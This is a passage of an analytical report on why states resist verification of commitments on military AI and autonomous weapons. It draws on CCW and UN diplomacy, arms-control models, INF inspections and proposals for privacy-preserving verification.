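The conference did not examine how states carry out the existing convention, which has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Nakamitsu blamed procedural disagreements and said she was disappointed, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. The last review conference was in 2021 and the next should be in 2031, so the parties may go ten years without reviewing the whole convention at this level. They still meet annually, but the failure makes it seem less likely that they will eventually question each other about software.

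#### The arguments about binding rules

Treaty supporters begin with the risk to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a lack of accountability. The three groups wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, arguing that discussion would otherwise stall while armies deployed the weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office is also concerned that weapons targeting people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them.

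Austria made the argument most relevant to verification when it told the September meeting that states need legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Without a shared rule, a state that honestly reports "human control" may mean something that another state would call a violation.

A working paper by ICRC (2026) recommends two rules that the experts' text lacks: a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people, and a restriction of other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. Investigators might be able to check such rules more easily than a requirement for human control. If they could recover the recognition software from a captured drone, they could test whether it reacts to people. But the state might have other versions of the software, and the same drone might hit people while aiming at a vehicle.

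Opponents of additional restrictions say that existing law is sufficient. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for such restrictions, and that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm. It also wants to leave the "specific forms and methods" of human control to each state, which is an argument for self-implementation on principle. If each state defines its own form of human control, no state can find another in breach of a common standard.

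Turkey said before the adoption that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The American position in November, five years of talks on optional guidelines, would have had a similar effect by putting off the question of a treaty until 2031. Britain and China were less definite in September. Britain wanted a mandate with broad support and said that the CCW was uniquely suited to the work, while China asked for a mandate acceptable to all.

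Opponents are right that a new treaty would not by itself settle what happened in an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding but has no inspectors. But a protocol could at least fix the wording against which others judge a state's conduct, and it could require states to report. Voluntary guidelines could include a request for reports too, but the political declarations have shown how little states have to supply when reporting is voluntary.

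### What the General Assembly hears

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few objectors cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. In December 2025 it adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China and Turkey were among those that abstained. Bruun and colleagues note that the United States had supported the previous year's resolution. They attribute the shift to a combination of the change of administration, worse relations between states and the resolution's wording.

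That resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, a disarmament committee on which every member state sits, approved another. According to Anews, the ICRC said after the review conference that 163 states had called there for an instrument to be negotiated. The number of supporters has barely changed in a year, and neither resolution requires any disclosure.

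The Assembly has, however, asked states to send their views to the Secretary-General. Seventy-three states did so for his 2024 report on autonomous weapons, but only 31, about one in six UN members, did so for his 2025 report on other military uses of AI. Bruun and colleagues read the difference as a sign that states have better developed positions on autonomous weapons than on the rest of military AI. If so, a state that did not reply is more likely to be unprepared than to be hiding something.

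In their submissions, states praised faster and more accurate analysis but worried about shorter decision times, escalation by mistake and the loss of human control. The Secretary-General's 2025 report lists 11 priorities for further talks, one of which is transparency and confidence-building measures. States were not asked how many targets their software had proposed in the past year, or how many an officer had rejected.

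In December 2025 the Assembly also decided, by 167 votes to 5, to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, open to all UN members, international organisations, companies and researchers. The United States and Russia again voted against. The participants were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, so the meeting continued an exchange of views and did not require any state to account for its conduct. A two-day consultation on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025 drew 96 states and let them raise matters that the CCW talks tend to leave out, such as police use of these weapons.

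The UN has since created a 40-member scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, but only for non-military uses, and military AI has no equivalent body. The panel might otherwise have been the natural place to collect technical findings on military systems, such as how often target-recognition programs fail when an enemy tries to deceive them. The Security Council debate on AI that South Korea held in September 2025 was not meant to produce a decision.

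### The promise on nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their public accounts of the meeting. They announced no reports, inspections or regular talks to support it, and no outsider is known to have a way to check it.

Past nuclear inspections would not help much in verifying commitments on military AI. Inspectors under New START counted missiles and warheads but had no access to the systems through which a president orders a launch. Those systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood them could try to block the order.

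The Lima wording is also narrower than the promise Britain, France and the United States made in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The 2022 promise covers the information on which a president decides as well as the decision. Under the Lima statement, an AI could interpret the radar data and alert the president to incoming missiles, and the commitment would still be met as long as the president gave the order. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, included the broader promise, but the November 2023 version left it out. In 2024 the Seoul summit returned to human control over nuclear weapons in the document that China did not endorse.

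In his 2025 report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all states with nuclear weapons to agree that humans would make any decision to use them. Rumsfeld argued that the Moscow Treaty could be trusted because neither side had an interest in evading it, and that argument is stronger for this commitment than for most. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would give up the most important decision of the office and risk a war started by a software error.

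Leaders' interest in human control can weaken if they fear that a surprise attack would kill them before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation in the 1980s. It could reportedly pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership broke off. A human would still have made the final decision, but with very little information. The system became widely known in the West only in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

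## Why states refuse access to their military AI

Nuclear launch systems are an extreme case, but governments also keep foreign inspectors away from ordinary armed drones, and partly for the same reason. An engineer who learns enough to confirm that a drone waits for an operator's approval may also learn how to jam it. The argument for refusing access has three premises:

1. A state cannot show that it keeps its promise without revealing how its weapon works.
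2. What it reveals helps a rival more than the rival's reassurance helps the state.
3. A state accepts checks only if it gains more from them than it loses.

If all three are true, an honest state will refuse inspectors as readily as one that is cheating, so other governments can infer little from a refusal.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rival states rarely limit their weapons, even though both would save money by doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival monitor it. To study why states don't do this, they built a mathematical model in which one state may secretly arm while another watches.

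Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat on a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the rival could offer in return for compliance, *G* is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss and the right side is its expected gain. With the invented figures λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 35 and *k* = 1, the rival needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting such an attempt.

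There is also a maximum level of access, beyond which the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or outbuild the other than to honour the deal. If the maximum in this example is 70 per cent, the two can agree on anything between 50 and 70. If it is 40 per cent, it falls below the minimum of 50 and no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman prove that without this trade-off some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

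The formula assumes that a state that cheats successfully will reveal its new strength at once, because it wants rivals to notice. A state that let its drones fire without human approval would have no such reason to reveal it, so a promise of human control probably needs more monitoring than the formula suggests.

Coe and Vaynman tested the idea on Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had no banned weapons left when the United States invaded in 2003, yet it had obstructed inspectors for years. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

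Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections of armies and air forces because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were, which might have led France to doubt Britain's guarantee to defend it. A defence ministry with unreliable target-recognition software has a similar reason to refuse access today, because its test records show where the software fails. By contrast, limits on large warships succeeded in 1922 and 1930 because spies and newspapers could follow battleship construction without permission.

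Coe and Vaynman chose these cases for their variety and rely largely on the writings of officials, who may have cited security to cover other motives. The Iraqi evidence is the strongest because it includes recordings of private meetings in which Saddam and his advisers discussed the danger from inspectors.

### Why drones are a hard case

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, counted as 29 episodes because some of the technologies changed over time. It assesses how easily an observer can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors must look. It also assesses how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, because inspectors see more unrelated secrets when it is widely used.

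| | Narrow uses | Widespread uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970 | 16 episodes, including warships, artillery and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | 5 episodes: drones since 2006, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970 |

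Some technologies are widely used by both militaries and civilians, and their military uses are hard to tell apart from their civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe call this category the "dead zone" because states have agreed to almost no limits on such technologies. The one exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

The failure of talks on anti-satellite weapons shows how difficulty with verification can block an agreement. In 1978 and 1979 the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Americans said they would never use it that way but could find no way for the Soviets to check. Hostility alone cannot explain the failure, because the two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in June 1979, while these talks were stalled.

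Vaynman and Volpe include armed drones in their data but not AI. They left out technologies that only improve other weapons, partly because states may have seen little benefit in limiting them. They place AI in the dead zone only as a prediction in their conclusion. They expect the difference between military and civilian AI to lie deep in the source code, and they expect AI to spread through both armed forces and economies. This is plausible, but states may also see little benefit in limiting military AI, in which case better inspections would not help.

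A promise of human control also depends on a distinction missing from the table, between an army drone that waits for a person's approval before attacking and an otherwise identical one that does not. In such cases, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to manage behaviour instead of capabilities, by observing the effects of what states do. This could work for a limit on how long or how far a drone may search, but it works poorly for human control, because a destroyed vehicle looks the same whether a person or the drone chose it as a target.

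### How much a check has to reveal

Verification does not always require a state to reveal how its weapon works. Mittelsteadt's verification zones would expose only the part of the software that releases the weapon, and the neutron measurement identified the SS-20 without anyone opening its warheads.

In an April 2026 article for Lawfare, Ben Harack, who led a 2025 study of AI verification, described a way to check AI models that reveals less than a human inspection. Both sides inspect a test program, which then runs on one side's private data and shows the other side only the result. A human inspector cannot forget what he saw on the way to a missile, but programmers can write code that keeps only the answer. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has demonstrated the method with Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, though not on a weapon. Harack thinks the method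 is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not trust current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

A rival can learn more from many narrow answers together than from each one separately. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest AI training runs. A long series of these reports could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Gubrud and Altmann's register of sealed attack records has the same weakness.

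Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. He cites a method that reduced information leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also fears a vicious circle in which a state restricts access because it worries about spying, and its rival then becomes more doubtful and demands more access.

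A state cannot prove much about its weapons without revealing something. Whether it reveals too much depends on what it gets in return.

### American inspectors at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty shows that rivals can accept deep access, but in the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Soviet Union refused a US proposal for inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and factory processes.

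In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for permanent access to only one factory, where a sensor would reveal little more than whether a departing missile was of the banned type. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders also reconsidered and concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants from July 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the American inspection agency. The Americans went to Votkinsk in Russia, where workers had assembled SS-20 missiles, and the Soviets went to a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans stayed for thirteen years and watched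 every truck that left the gate, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Each side also made short visits to other sites. By June 1989 the Americans had carried out 245 inspection missions and the Soviets 97, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

The Soviets objected when the Americans installed CargoScan, a machine that imaged the contents of railway wagons. The two sides agreed on technical and operational changes that met Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the treaty allowed. The Soviets had the right to install a similar machine in Utah but chose not to.

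The inspections at Votkinsk show that inspections do not always help a rival more than the inspected state. But the inspectors there watched the factory gate and did not move freely through the workshops. Both governments had also decided to destroy the missiles, so they had less reason to protect the missiles' secrets. By contrast, a state that promises human control of its drones still has the drones, and may soon use them against the inspectors' country. Watching a gate also works for missiles because they have to pass through it to leave the factory, but a drone crew can change a setting anywhere.

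States may also gain less from opening their military AI to inspection than they did from nuclear inspections. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use the planned nuclear inspections for industrial espionage. But they also saw that Moscow could confirm West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, and so would have less reason to attack. A state that proved humans controlled its drones might lower the risk that a nervous neighbour fires first, but its survival would rarely depend on this.

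A neutral inspector who reported only "complies" or "does not comply" would in theory remove the trade-off, but rival states seem to prefer using their own inspectors. Using a database at Uppsala University, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that in 58 of 61 verification arrangements between two states, the two inspected each other. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a state may doubt that a neutral body will report what it finds, or fear that the other side has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

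### Legal protection for satellites

A state can also let its rival watch from a distance and promise not to interfere. In the 1972 agreements limiting missile defences and long-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The INF and START treaties contained similar clauses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment in the Uppsala data, all in treaties between two states. Their count is incomplete, because the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original signatories, also has such clauses.

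These clauses legalised spying that both sides were already doing, so they exposed few extra secrets. Vaynman has co-written two explanations of why satellites were good enough for verification by 1972 but not in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles had become easier to recognise, because the Soviets had moved them into silos, away from their spacecraft launch pads. Better sensors could overcome many difficulties if the first explanation is right but fewer if the second is, and a drone's settings have no outward features for them to recognise.

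Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a treaty on AI could protect the monitoring of power use and chip shipments from interference. The equivalent for drones might be a promise not to wipe flight logs or destroy wrecks to hinder investigators. Armies would probably reject such a promise, since the logs would also help an enemy.

### Demonstrating compliance without a treaty

A state could prove its compliance on its own, without negotiations. Patton and Podvig (2025) call this demonstrative verification in their UNIDIR report *Verification Without a Treaty*. The state makes a clear public commitment, publishes a procedure for demonstrating compliance, and relies on tools that anyone can use, mainly commercial satellites.

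In one example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to load no more than 100. It publishes a list of all the silos and 200 hashes, each of which stands for one empty silo. Twice a year, a public source of random numbers picks one hash. This source could be a Chilean university's service that draws on earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. The state reveals which silo the hash stands for and opens it the next day so that satellites can photograph the inside. It would open only 20 silos in ten years.

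Suppose the state secretly kept 150 missiles in silos. Only 150 silos would really be empty, so if the list contained no duplicates, 50 of its 200 entries would be false. Each draw would have a 25 per cent chance of picking a loaded silo, and after four draws the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68.

This assumes that the state cannot empty a silo between the draw and the demonstration. Patton and Podvig think a day is too short to do this. But they estimate that removing the warheads takes several hours and removing the missile several more, so the margin seems small.

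States have shown restraint without a treaty before. In 1991 and 1992 the American and Russian presidents pledged to remove nuclear weapons from surface ships, but the pledges did not provide for checks. Patton and Podvig are certain that the United States kept its pledge, because outsiders can follow its military planning and purchases. They are less confident about Russia. France dismantled its plants for making nuclear bomb material and invited observers to watch.

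The weakness of inviting foreign observers is that the state decides what to show them. In January 2019 Russia presented a missile to foreign military attachés after the United States had accused it of breaking the INF Treaty, but the dispute continued. Patton and Podvig also note that rivals may decline an invitation.

Satellite images can show what is inside an open silo, but not whether a drone's software waits for approval. A defence ministry could still publish the hashes of its attack records and let a public lottery decide which recordings a panel of outsiders watches, so that nobody could accuse it of choosing the flattering ones. The panel would know nothing about attacks the ministry had not recorded. The ministry would also not see a rival's recordings in return, which gives it less reason to begin.

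### Whether secrecy is the real reason

Governments say they refuse access to protect secrets, but some may oppose the limits themselves and find it convenient to say that nobody can verify them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, doubts that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. If it is right, better inspection methods would make no difference. The INF Treaty is some evidence against this view, because the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up an entire class of missiles.

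Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments pursue arms control for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability. A state seeking advantage will want limits on weapons in which its rival leads, and will look for faults in any limit on its own weapons.

During the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers came from political rather than scientific judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

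Daley also draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's account of the debate over a full ban on nuclear tests. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. Opponents of the ban assumed the conditions that most favoured a cheat, and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban. A government can therefore use unverifiability as a pretext even when the doubt is real.

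One way to tell whether a government is protecting secrets or opposes the limit itself is to offer it a check that reveals little. A government protecting secrets should then resist less, as the Soviet Union did before the INF Treaty, while one that opposes the limit will raise another objection.

Some evidence suggests that states refuse access to their military AI to protect secrets. Turkey objected in the CCW to any duty to share source code, and the 2026 REAIM document includes a national security exception.

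But governments have also rejected texts that would not have given anyone access to their military AI. The United States and China did not endorse the REAIM document, although it is voluntary. In the CCW, Russia opposed new rules, citing existing law and the advantages of autonomous weapons, and the United States wanted only optional guidelines. No government has offered to test Altmann's scheme for sealed attack records, which he designed to reveal as little as possible, although this may only mean that governments have other priorities.

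Opposition to limits seems to explain more of the current deadlock than fear of inspectors does, at least for Russia and the United States. Secrecy would matter more if the two countries accepted a rule and had to agree on how to verify compliance.

### Why verified agreements became rare

Deep access has been unusual. In the Uppsala database, Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe among the agreements that states have abandoned.

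Wan and colleagues attribute the peak to "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", which began late in the Cold War and ended with the optimism that followed the Soviet collapse. They also write that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. The second explanation fits Votkinsk better, because a government that trusted its rival would not have posted inspectors at the factory gate for thirteen years.

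Vaynman's later book stresses domestic politics. Leadership changes or social unrest make a rival's intentions uncertain, and a state that had always expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. This fits the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Some of the peak probably also reflects one-time work, such as banning chemical weapons and dealing with what the Soviet Union left behind.

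On Vaynman's account, access to military AI may depend less on new inspection methods than on who governs in Moscow, Beijing and Washington. Wan and colleagues propose that willing states write a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for those governments to change, as 111 states did when they signed the ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of that ban. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its inspectors would have no right to examine their drones.
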